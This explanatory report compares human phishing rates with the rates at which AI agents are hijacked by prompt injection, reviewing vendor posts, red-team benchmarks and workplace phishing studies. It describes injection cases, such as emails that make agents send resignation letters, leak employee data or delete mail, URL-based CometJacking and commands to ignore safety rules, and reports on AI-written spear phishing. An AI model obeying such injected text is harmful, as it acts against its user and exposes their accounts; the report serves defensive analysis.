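# Human phishing rates as a yardstick for how often AI agents may be hijacked

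## Prompt injection, phishing and the vendors' comparison

A prompt injection is text that someone places in content an AI system will read, to make the system do something its user did not ask for. The text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation or a shared document. Prompt injections matter most for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent opens pages, fills in forms and sends messages, often in accounts its user has already logged in to.

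Several companies that sell agents compare prompt injection with online scams. Spam filters, warnings and staff training have reduced those scams without ending them, and people still use email. The comparison also seems to offer a yardstick, because organisations have long counted how many of their staff fall for fake messages. How useful the yardstick is depends partly on what the companies claim, and their claims differ more than their critics tend to acknowledge.

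### How an injection hijacks an agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) gives a clear example involving the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent goes through the inbox, finds the attacker's email and treats the instruction as authoritative. It sends the resignation letter to the chief executive and never writes the out-of-office reply.

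OpenAI found this attack with an automated attacker it had trained to search for such weaknesses, and then retrained the agent. According to *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, the updated agent detects the injection and asks the user how to proceed.

The user in this story made no mistake. They made an ordinary request for an out-of-office reply, and the attack didn't require them to open the attacker's email. It works because a language model processes the user's request and the email as one stream of words, with no hard barrier to keep the email from acting as a command. Companies train their models to give the user's words priority. This usually works, but training only makes the model likely to do so, while older software would enforce it as a rule. George Chalhoub of University College London, quoted by Nolan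 (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, says an injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions".

A successful injection hijacks the agent, which then carries out the attacker's aim. Other injections fail because the model ignores them or a safeguard stops them. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as a classifier that scans incoming text or a request for the user's confirmation.

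What a hijacked agent can do depends on the permissions its user has given it. OpenAI's list includes forwarding a sensitive email, sending money, and editing or deleting files in the cloud. Microsoft (2025) describes a subtler leak, a covert channel in which the attacker learns one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, just by watching whether the agent uses a certain tool. Microsoft also lists phishing links from trusted sources among the possible results, so a hijacked agent can be used to deceive people.

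### Phishing and the attack success rate

Phishing, the human counterpart of prompt injection, uses a deceptive message to get a person to click a link, give up credentials or send money. It is one form of social engineering, which is the manipulation of people through impersonation, misplaced trust or pressure. Organisations usually measure how susceptible their staff are to phishing by sending them simulated messages and recording the click rate, the share of recipients who click.

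The usual measure for agents is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that hijack the agent. Interpreting it requires knowing the unit counted, which may be a single attempt, a scenario or a user. The Decoder reported that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025, succeeded more than three times in ten. When Anthropic announced a new version of its browser extension, it reported a rate of 1.4% for the same model, from a different test and with its latest safeguards switched on. In Anthropic's test, an adaptive attacker, which changes its attack after seeing what failed, had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. The 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

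### OpenAI's version of the comparison

OpenAI has drawn the parallel more often and more fully than any other vendor. Its explainer for ordinary users, *Understanding prompt injections*, defines prompt injection as "a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI". OpenAI adds that injections try to trick AI systems in the same way that phishing emails try to trick people into giving away sensitive information.

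The sentence that critics quote most comes from the December 2025 post, in which OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", is "unlikely to ever ...". The company added that it was optimistic about reducing the real-world risk over time, by finding attacks before outsiders do and by making them more difficult and costly. It also set a goal that users should be able to trust the agent with a browser as they would trust "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had used nearly the same words when Atlas launched in October.

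OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection*, posted on 11 March 2026 by Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu, uses the parallel to make an argument about engineering. It begins by describing how attacks have changed. Early injections could be as simple as a line added to a Wikipedia article with instructions for visiting AI agents, and models often followed the instructions. As models improved, attackers began to surround them with the kind of pretext a con artist would use on a person.

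The post reproduces one such email, which outside researchers had reported to OpenAI in 2025. It opens like ordinary office correspondence, following up on restructuring materials and mentioning role descriptions to finish and a budget to check with the finance team. The next paragraphs are written for the reader's AI assistant. They falsely tell the assistant that it has full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles, and direct it to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked the assistant to do deep research on the day's emails and to check every source about a new-employee process.

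The 50% figure applies only to one attack that researchers already knew to be effective, paired with one very broad request that leads the agent straight to the email. It does not measure the share of all injections that succeed or the chance that an attacker hijacks a given user's agent. The first half of the email could also deceive a tired employee, but the second half is written for a machine and would probably seem strange to a human reader.

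Shadwell and Spânu concluded from such cases that a company should assume some manipulation will succeed and limit the harm it can do, much as it caps the refunds a customer-service worker can hand out. Many security firms recommend an "AI firewall", a filter that sorts incoming text into malicious and harmless before the agent sees it. Shadwell and Spânu argued that, for such a filter, spotting a well-made pretext is like trying to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. Their post said that a "maximally intelligent" model should resist social engineering better than a human agent does. OpenAI gave no date or hijacking rate for this forecast, and noted that such a model is not always feasible or cost-effective for a given application.

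### Persistence, design and threshold

The comparison can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The persistence claim is that nobody will fully solve scams or prompt injection. The design claim is that defences organisations built to allow for human error also suit agents. The threshold claim is that an agent is good enough once attackers hijack it no more often than they deceive people.

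OpenAI states the persistence claim outright. Anthropic comes close, but speaks only about the present when it says that injection is "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent is immune. It hopes that agents will eventually handle high-value tasks without significant risk from injections. Google's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls injection an open challenge and the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable", because it must read untrusted pages. Parker does not forecast whether that will change. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, does not appear to have compared injection to scams, and in at least one case it spoke of injection as an ordinary bug. After Brave, a rival browser maker, disclosed a vulnerability in August 2025, Perplexity's head of communications announced that the company had fixed it, according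 to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Two months after the disclosure, Brave found new ways to attack Comet through screenshots.

A more recent result gives some reason to doubt that the problem will persist. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, across 129 browser scenarios. This required two extra safeguards, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them the rate was 3.7%. Anthropic was reporting on its own products, and even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of 2%. The result therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's claim that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved". Very little could, because the claim would be true whether attacks succeeded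 one time in three or one time in a million. Somebody deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the actual rate.

The design claim has more content. Microsoft, like OpenAI, makes it explicitly. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) recommends that no agent's access go beyond its role and purpose, and describes this as "the same security approach we take to employee accounts, software and devices". Security engineers call this principle least privilege, and since it also applies to software and devices, it was never specific to human weakness. Google's case is similar. Parker titles one part of his post "Detecting 'social engineering' of agents", but the defences he relies on come mostly from browser engineering, especially the rules that keep one website from reading another's data. Anthropic's extension asks for permission site by site and for confirmation before risky actions,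 and the company defends these measures without comparing them to managing staff. The design claim could thus be right even if agents and people fail in quite different ways and at quite different rates.

None of these companies states the threshold claim in the posts considered here. OpenAI comes closest. Trusting an agent like a security-aware colleague is a human standard, but OpenAI presents it as a long-term goal. Such a colleague is also well above average, so the standard is stricter than the ordinary employee's click rate. OpenAI's forecast about a maximally intelligent model concerns what a model could do and leaves open whether matching people would be enough.

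Anthropic's statements count against attributing the threshold claim to it. The company did use the comparison in August 2025, when it released the extension to 1,000 testers and wrote in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that browser agents face injections "just as people encounter phishing attempts in their inboxes". One of the attacks in its tests was a phishing email, supposedly from an employer, that asked for the deletion of emails in the name of "mailbox hygiene". Before Anthropic added its new defences, Claude deleted the emails. The defences cut the attack success rate across the company's test cases from 23.6% to 11.2%, which is within the range of many human click rates. A company that believed the threshold claim might have stopped there, but Anthropic wanted the figure "much closer to zero" before a wider release. Later, with the rate near 1% on a different test, it wrote that this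 "still represents meaningful risk".

Still, it opened the extension to every Max plan subscriber at that point, and said the improvements had informed the decision. Any company that ships an agent accepts some rate of hijacking in practice, but there is no public statement that the human phishing rate sets the limit.

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), a paper on agents that handle email, compares human and agent failure rates more directly than the vendors do, but to make the opposite point. It cites human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% in controlled phishing simulations and contrasts them with agents that failed more than 97% of the time. It treats the gap as a measure of how much an agent can magnify the risk. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had optimised those agents' standing instructions to make them fail, while the human figures describe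 people under more or less normal conditions.

### The Decoder's objection

The best-known criticism of the comparison is The Decoder's article on the December post, which calls the comparison misleading. The Decoder argues that phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, trust and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. In The Decoder's view, by equating the two problems the company moves responsibility onto users, "or at least suggests" that agents may fall for scams because people do and still use the internet. That last suggestion is the threshold claim, which is The Decoder's inference and not something OpenAI wrote.

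Good evidence supports The Decoder on the technical flaw. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier (2025) relays an account of CometJacking, an attack that places a malicious instruction inside a web address. Perplexity's Comet browser treated part of the address as a request to consult the agent's memory and connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. The attacker needed no password. This attack has no human equivalent, because a person may click on a bad link but won't carry out instructions written in the address.

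The architectural flaw does not explain every failure. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on plain confidence tricks. In its simulation, a second language model plays an impostor who gains the agent's cooperation over many turns of chat and asks for increasing sums, such as $50 for parking and later $3,000 for a surgery deposit. The impostor can use only ordinary messages and cannot plant instructions in the agent's tool results. An attack succeeds if the agent transfers money or gives away sensitive information. On the 160 Chinese-language tasks, the success rate ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. These agents had no injected instructions to confuse with their user's. They acted on a false story, as fraud victims do, and to that extent OpenAI's term "social engineering" applies literally.

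The researchers then let the impostor add direct commands, for instance that the agent should ignore its safety rules and make the transfer immediately.

| Model | Confidence trick alone | With injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

The safety prompt is a warning added to the agent's standing instructions, roughly like a briefing for an employee. It almost eliminated GPT-5.4's losses to ordinary tricks, but nearly half of the attacks that carried commands still succeeded. Opus 4.6 did better when the attacks carried commands, possibly because the commands made them easier to recognize. He and colleagues conclude that resisting social engineering and resisting injection are independent abilities. That seems too strong, since the same four models did worst in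 both conditions. But a model can be good at one and poor at the other, which allows a more precise version of The Decoder's objection than the article gave. An agent could become as hard to deceive as a careful colleague and still obey a sentence that no colleague would mistake for an order.

The point about training is weaker. Phishing training has only a small effect on how often people click. Models can learn too, and OpenAI and Anthropic both train theirs on prompt injections. When OpenAI retrained its browser agent against attacks it had found, every Atlas user received the new version, which no course for employees could match. The Decoder is right that this work falls to the vendor, but it does not follow that only people can be taught.

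The objection is strongest on responsibility. The December post ends by advising users to keep the agent logged out where possible, review its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with the whole inbox. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection for years, raised the same worry two months before The Decoder. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) calls such security decisions an unfair burden on almost any user. He also rejects the comparison to a trusted colleague. He would let a friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing it, and an AI system can't be held accountable in that way.

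OpenAI's best reply is that the comparison puts the burden on whoever designs the system. An employer, rather than the customers, is expected to protect a shop from a gullible clerk by limiting what the clerk can do. The March 2026 post applies the same reasoning when it advises developers to ask what controls a human agent would need in the same position. Willison's answer to another of Stuckey's analogies supports this reply. Stuckey had likened injections to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, about which everyone had to learn responsible habits. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned them, and credits the greater success on mobile phones to platforms that tightly restrict what software can do.

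So the design claim answers the charge of shifting responsibility if the vendor acts as the employer, which vendors of consumer products don't always do. An employee who receives a dubious request has the support of a security department, while a person using a browser agent at home has to give the instructions, supervise the work and approve the payments. OpenAI's Watch Mode, for example, is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user stops looking at the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site in October 2025, the agent carried on after he switched to another application.

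## How often people fall for phishing

In simulated phishing attacks on tens of thousands of employees, researchers have reported failure rates from under 2% to over 50%. Much of that spread appears within a single workforce, so differences between careful and careless organisations can't explain all of it. The rate also depends on which step of the attack the researchers counted, how many emails each person received, and how well the emails fitted the recipient's work.

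### From opening an email to completing the harm

In a typical phishing attack, the recipient opens the email, clicks the link, reaches a fake login page and enters a password, which the attacker uses to get into the account. Some people drop out at each step. Some report the message to their security team, occasionally after clicking.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyses these steps in the logs of a large research university, which ran 17 simulated phishing campaigns on 19,341 faculty and staff between June 2016 and February 2020. Recipients clicked the link in 12.47% of the emails and reported 5.62%. In the campaigns that tracked opening, they opened 35.15% of the emails. In those that asked for credentials, they entered them 2.99% of the time. The failure rate was therefore about one in eight if failure means clicking, and about one in thirty-three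 if it means entering credentials.

About 35% of recipients apparently opened the email and 12% clicked, so roughly a third of those who opened it went on to click. This estimate is rough because not every campaign tracked opening, and the usual tracking method, a hidden image, fails in some email programs. But it suggests that the ordinary click rate makes people look more discerning than they are, because it includes people who never opened the email. An agent that has to go through a whole inbox reads every email, so its rate isn't lowered by unread ones.

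In another respect the click rate makes people look worse, because a hijacked agent has carried out the attacker's aim, while a person who clicks has usually only reached a web page. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), a paper on the fake sites behind such links, notes that a click is often not enough to compromise the recipient's system, because security tools check links and block automatic downloads. But sometimes a click alone can do the harm, as in a "drive-by download", where the page exploits a weakness in the browser to install malicious software.

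### Two percent, a third or over half at one hospital

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a workforce has no single failure rate. It covers 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Each employee was due to receive one simulated phishing email in each of eight months between January and October 2023. The medical centre used ten different emails, and employees were randomly assigned which ones they received and in what order. A click counted as a failure.

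The least effective email claimed that the recipient's Outlook account was under suspension, and 1.82% of recipients clicked. An email about vacation policy got 30.80% of recipients to click, and one about the dress code got 27.65%. Emails with similar themes could have very different click rates. Open enrolment for benefits is a personnel matter, like vacation policy, but the email about it got only 7.62%. Three emails that offered a shared document or a document to sign all had click rates between 9% and 10%.

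The phishing rate for the medical centre's employees in 2023 depends on the email, the time period and the method of counting. The rate was 2% for the account-suspension email and 31% for the vacation-policy email. The average over all ten emails, weighted by the number of recipients, was 12.7%. The share of employees who had clicked at least once was 9.7% after the first month and 56% after eight months.

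The 56% would probably have kept rising with a ninth and a tenth email, since hundreds of employees who had avoided the first seven clicked on the eighth. About 26% of employees clicked at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. A cumulative figure like the 56% means little without the number of emails sent. The comparable figure for an agent is the result of repeated attempts on the same user, not of a single attempt.

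Ho and colleagues removed anyone who had not logged in to the email system during the study, which gives a higher and more realistic rate than a count that includes dormant accounts. The medical centre also configured its email system to let the simulated messages through, so the rates measure how people respond to phishing that has already passed the filters. If a vendor reports an agent's hijacking rate with its classifiers switched on, the comparable human rate would be for a person and a spam filter together.

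### Warnings and the step after the click

Ho and colleagues recorded only clicks, so their data can't show how many employees would have given up a password. An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), also recorded what employees did after clicking. It took place at a firm of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Between July 2019 and October 2020, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight simulated phishing emails. Five contained a link and three an attachment, and all imitated bulk phishing.

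The employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails. On 4.14% of the emails, they also took what Lain and colleagues call a dangerous action, such as entering credentials or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). Over the 15 months, 32.10% of employees clicked at least once and 25.43% took a dangerous action at least once.

The 5.67% average click rate understates how often people click without a warning, because two-thirds of the employees saw one. The company divided participants into three equal groups. One saw the emails unchanged, another saw a short warning above each email that it looked suspicious, and the third saw a longer warning that gave reasons. Each group received roughly 39,300 emails. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 and 1,289 for the other two, so the click rate was about 10% without a warning and about 3.5% with one. The rates for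 dangerous actions were about 7.6% without a warning and 2.4% with one.

The experiment probably gives an upper limit on how much warnings would help a real company, because every simulated email the two warned groups received carried a warning. A real filter will miss some phishing emails, and those will reach people without a warning.

At this company, about 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action. At the university, the rate of giving up credentials was about a quarter of the click rate, although the two figures cover partly different campaigns. The share of clicks that lead to harm therefore varies. The medical centre's average click rate of 12.7% would correspond to about 9% of employees giving up credentials or doing something equally dangerous if they behaved like the company's employees, and about 3% if they behaved like people at the university.

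A dangerous action doesn't always mean that an attack would have succeeded. The company didn't record the passwords that employees typed or check whether they were correct, so someone who suspected a trick and typed nonsense would have counted as a victim. Simulations of this kind also can't measure the final step, in which an attacker uses the password, because there is no real attacker. The large field studies therefore contain no human figure that exactly matches the hijacking of an AI agent.

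### Easy and hard emails

The spread at the medical centre suggests that emails could be graded by difficulty, so that each click rate is reported with a measure of how convincing the email was. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed such a measure, the Phish Scale. It rates an email by the number of visible cues that something is wrong, such as spelling mistakes or a strange web address, and by how closely the email's premise matches what the recipient expects at work. An email with few cues and a close match is rated hard to detect.

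Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested the scale at an American financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. IT security staff at the firm graded 19 email templates, and each of 12,511 employees received one email. Employees clicked on 7.0% of easy emails, 8.7% of medium ones and 15.0% of hard ones, or 10.4% overall.

The scale works in that harder emails caught more people, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Difficulty accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who clicked. Rozema and Davis attribute this to how seldom anyone clicks. The click rate for hard emails was only about twice the rate for easy ones, while the most effective email at the medical centre drew 17 times as many clicks as the least effective.

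*Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. 7.22% of the employees clicked, and preliminary survey results suggest no difference in clicking between types of cue. The study is a poster, not a full paper, but it gives some reason to doubt that counting visible flaws can explain most of the variation in click rates. How well an email fits a person's working life may matter more, since nearly every employee, for example, has an interest in the vacation policy.

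Based on their result, Rozema and Davis warn that an organisation aiming for a click rate of around 2% can reach it by sending test emails that are easy to spot. Its employees might still do badly against a competent attacker, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot tell whether they would.

Simulations also leave out some of the most effective deceptions. Lain and colleagues planned a CEO fraud email, in which the sender poses as the chief executive, but the company cancelled it after it confused staff. Rozema and Davis excluded emails about family emergencies to avoid distressing people. Real attackers don't observe these limits, so simulations probably understate how often people fall for the worst attacks.

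### What training changes

If training could bring the human rate close to zero, the right yardstick for an agent would be a trained employee. The three experiments above all tested training and found little benefit.

Ho and colleagues ran the most informative trial. The medical centre randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Members of the other four groups who clicked immediately saw training material, which differed between groups in whether it was interactive and whether it discussed the specific email. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the annual security course and whether they clicked.

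The small effect is less surprising given how little people used the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The material also reached only those who had just clicked, usually a small minority in a given month. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than others in the interactive groups. This might be because thorough training works, or because conscientious people both finish their training and avoid suspicious links. Employees who completed several sessions of the static material did worse with each additional one.

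At the company Lain and colleagues studied, training seemed to do harm. Half the participants saw an educational page if they took a dangerous action. That half clicked 3,593 times over the experiment, and the other half clicked 3,087 times. Lain and colleagues suggest that the page may have given people a false sense of security about the company's IT protections. The page was voluntary, and they limit their conclusion to training delivered this way. A later experiment by the same group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small improvements. But according to Ho and colleagues, training in that experiment worked no better than emails that only warned of consequences for failing again, so most of the benefit may come from the reminder.

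Rozema and Davis found no significant effect either, but their data can't support a claim as strong as their title. The firm needed nearly everyone to take the annual course, which left only 462 employees in the control group. Of these, 9.8% clicked, compared with 10.5% of the trained employees. With a control group that small, chance could shift the difference by nearly three points in either direction, so the result is compatible with the 1.7-point benefit that Ho and colleagues found. Training also seemed to help more with hard emails than with easy ones, by nine or ten percentage points, though Rozema and Davis do not count this as a confirmed effect.

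Training is hard to judge partly because some people are more likely to click than others. At the university, 20% of employees who clicked in one campaign also clicked in the next, against 9% of those who had not. Hydari and colleagues attribute between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of this gap to the experience of clicking and then seeing the training page, and the rest mainly to lasting differences between people, such as their jobs or technical skills. At the lower estimate, lasting differences may explain 85% to 90% of repeat clicking, but at the upper one they would explain less than half. On average, then, the experience made people slightly more likely to click again. Pages that appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb and encouraged people to report suspicious emails reduced this effect to about zero, but did not make people less likely to click.

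Companies that sell training have an interest in how these results are presented. An organisation that sends a hard email before the course and an easy one afterwards will see its click rate fall even if nobody has learned anything, so Ho and colleagues insist on a control group. Sellers can also understate the effect of training. Phished's *Traditional Phishing Training Doesn't Work* reports the San Diego trial as showing that common simulations and embedded training "have no impact", and recommends a "holistic" approach instead. The trial found a small but statistically significant impact. A seller's percentage deserves little weight unless the seller also discloses the emails used, the control group and the outcome counted.

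Warnings are more relevant than training to someone judging an agent. Training at the medical centre reduced clicking by less than two percentage points, while a one-line warning at the company Lain and colleagues studied cut it by about two-thirds. The human rate therefore depends much more on the tools an employer provides than on training.

### Reporting

The click rate also leaves out how often people report phishing, which benefits their colleagues. At Walmart, 16.81% of employees reported the simulated email, more than twice the share who clicked. At the financial technology firm, the reporting rate was 9.6%, close to the click rate, and at the university people clicked more than twice as often as they reported. When Lain and colleagues gave employees a reporting button, the employees used it on about 9% of the simulated emails. They also reported thousands of other suspicious messages,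 which exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before.

Early reports can protect people who have not yet opened the email. Lain and colleagues conclude that a large organisation could detect a new campaign within a few minutes of its launch. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 templates that received both. For those nine, the typical lead was about half an hour, so the security team would need an automated response to make use of it.

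Two organisations with the same click rate are therefore not equally safe if their reporting rates differ. If one in ten employees clicks and nobody reports the email, the attacker can continue undisturbed, but if one in six reports it, the security team may be able to remove it from the remaining inboxes.

### Phishing emails written by AI

Most of these studies used templates sent to many people. Attackers also write to individuals, which is called spear phishing. This used to be expensive because attackers had to research each target, but language models have made it cheaper.

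In the best-known experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) built a tool that searched the web for information about a target, wrote a profile and composed a personal email. They randomly divided 101 participants into four groups. The share who clicked was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now several generations old, wrote the automated emails.

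These figures do not establish that half of all people fall for AI-written phishing. Each group had only about 25 members, so a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The participants had answered flyers and emails at universities, and the researchers had told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so an unexpected message about their field would have seemed less strange to them than to an employee at work. The experts' email proposed a research collaboration, which especially suited students and researchers. The finding that AI matched the experts is also uncertain, because groups this small could hide a large difference. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the work, gives the same click rates.

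In August 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues published a much larger successor, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, with about 7,700 participants. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), the participants were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The system started with only their email addresses, which it used as search queries to find each person's work and interests. Personalised messages had nearly three times the click rate of generic ones. Phishing Tackle, which sells phishing training, puts the cost at about three US cents per message.

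A threefold increase is smaller than the jump from 12% to 54% in the 2024 experiment, but it is the better guide because it comes from a large number of people in an ordinary workplace. It also fits the evidence on how people perceive such emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written messages for quality and suspiciousness, and they found messages less suspicious when they seemed more personal. These ratings are opinions about example messages and don't measure how often people would click.

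Cheap personalisation makes human phishing rates harder to use as a standard. If AI makes phishing more effective, the human rate rises, and an agent could meet a standard based on it without improving. The figures from 2016 to 2020 describe people facing the attacks of that time. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, recommends that organisations assume personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and apply their containment measures more rigorously.

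### What a human figure must state

The table compares the five large workforce studies, but it does not show differences in the emails or in the help that employees received. The averages for the medical centre and the reporting rate for the company that Lain and colleagues studied come from the published counts.

| Study | Workforce | Emails per person | Clicked | Gave credentials or similar | Reported |
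|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Medical centre | Up to 8 | 12.7% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Lain and colleagues | Logistics, finance and transport company | 8 | 5.67% | 4.14% | 9.4% |
| Hydari and colleagues | University | About 10 | 12.47% | 2.99% | 5.62% |
| Rozema and Davis | Financial technology firm | 1 | 10.4% | Not measured | 9.6% |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Walmart | One campaign | 7.22% | Not given | 16.81% |

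All the percentages in the table are shares of emails. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* cites a human failure range of roughly 9% to 20%, which overlaps with the click rates but is well above the shares for credentials. Anyone who quotes a human figure as a yardstick should therefore say which outcome it counts, and whether it is a share of emails delivered, emails opened or people who failed at least once. If it is a share of people, they should also give the number of emails. They should describe the email, including whether the attacker tailored it to the recipient, and any filters or warnings in place. They should also give the date, because a personalized email now costs a few cents.

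The nearest human equivalent of an agent's hijacking rate is probably the 7.6% of emails on which employees in Lain and colleagues' study took a dangerous action when shown no warning. That figure is for a single bulk email from a sender who does not adapt, and it covers nothing after the employee submits a password or enables a macro. The corresponding figure for an agent is its hijacking rate for one attempt with a generic injection and no outside safeguards. For an agent whose safeguards flag suspicious content, the closer match is the 2.4% among employees who saw a warning.

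## How often AI agents are hijacked in tests

Anthropic gives a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives 33.6% for the same model. The two figures come from different tests. Anthropic's, 1.4% before rounding, is the success rate of individual attacks on a browser agent with the newest safeguards. The 33.6% is the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, in which the agent used software tools rather than a browser. The benchmark rate was 4.7% for a single attack and 63% for 100 attacks, so most of the gap between 1% and 33.6% comes from the number of attempts.

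The benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 presents the results in two charts. One covers only attacks planted in material that the agent reads. The other adds attacks by malicious users who address the model directly, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. The chart for planted attacks is the relevant one for hijacking, but The Decoder's 33.6% could come from either. The combined chart seems more likely, since Anthropic later reported rates between about 5% and 21% for planted attacks on three newer models, even with 100 attempts, though those models may have been more resistant.

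Such confusion is common because the industry has no standard way to measure prompt injection. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by spring 2026 and found that no two disclosures matched. To interpret a rate, readers need to know what the testers counted, how many attempts they made, which safeguards were on, where the agent was working and how they obtained their attacks.

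### Attempts and scenarios

In Anthropic's November 2025 browser test, the attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work. Without safeguards, 8.0% of its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. The safeguards from the browser extension's first release lowered the rate only to 7.6%. Improved safeguards, which included a better classifier and new standing instructions for the agent, lowered it to 1.4%.

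These rates are percentages of the attacks that the agent encountered. Agents find their own way through a website, and some never open the page that contains the injection. If Anthropic had counted those cases as failed attacks, an agent that got lost early would have looked safe. Another Claude model judged whether each attack had worked. According to Anthropic, it sometimes counted a failed attack as successful but almost never missed a successful one, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

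With 100 attempts per environment, a 1.4% success rate means an average of 1.4 successes in each. The chart doesn't show whether the successes came from a few weak environments or from almost all of them.

Anthropic's more recent system cards give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Two models can compare differently on these two measures. In a browser test with 129 scenarios, ten attempts at each and no safeguards, Anthropic found that 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5, another model of the same generation. Attempts succeeded about four times as often against Opus 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was similar, at 11 for Opus 5 and nine for Sonnet 5. The percentages imply about 48 successes against Opus 5 and 12 against Sonnet 5, so in those scenarios more than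 four in ten attempts worked against Opus 5, compared with little more than one in ten against Sonnet 5.

An average over attempts can also hide a single weak spot. In a test where Opus 5 operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.54% of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. The 0.54% average would be a poor guide to the risk for a user whose work resembles that scenario.

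### The model and the product around it

Safeguards made a much larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8, whose system card Anthropic published in May 2026. The attacks in this browser test came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios. With the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, these rates fell to 0.5% and 3.9%.

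VentureBeat points out that the 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own products, the browser extension Claude in Chrome and the agent Claude Cowork. Developers who build their own agents through Anthropic's programming interface get the model without those products' safeguards, so the figure for their browser agents is 31.5% unless they add safeguards themselves.

The hijacking rate also depends on a product's settings. Anthropic's rate of zero for Opus 5 in the browser required auto mode, which combines a classifier that blocks dangerous actions with probes. The probes are small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of an injection, and Claude Cowork runs them even when auto mode is off. Anthropic gives no figure for Cowork without auto mode, but the rate is somewhere between the 3.70% it measured for the bare model and the zero it measured in the safest configuration.

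This is also why Opus 4.8 has two sets of figures with safeguards on. In the May card, Anthropic reported successful attacks in five of 129 scenarios (3.9%). In the Opus 5 card, it reported one of 129 for the same model, this time with auto mode.

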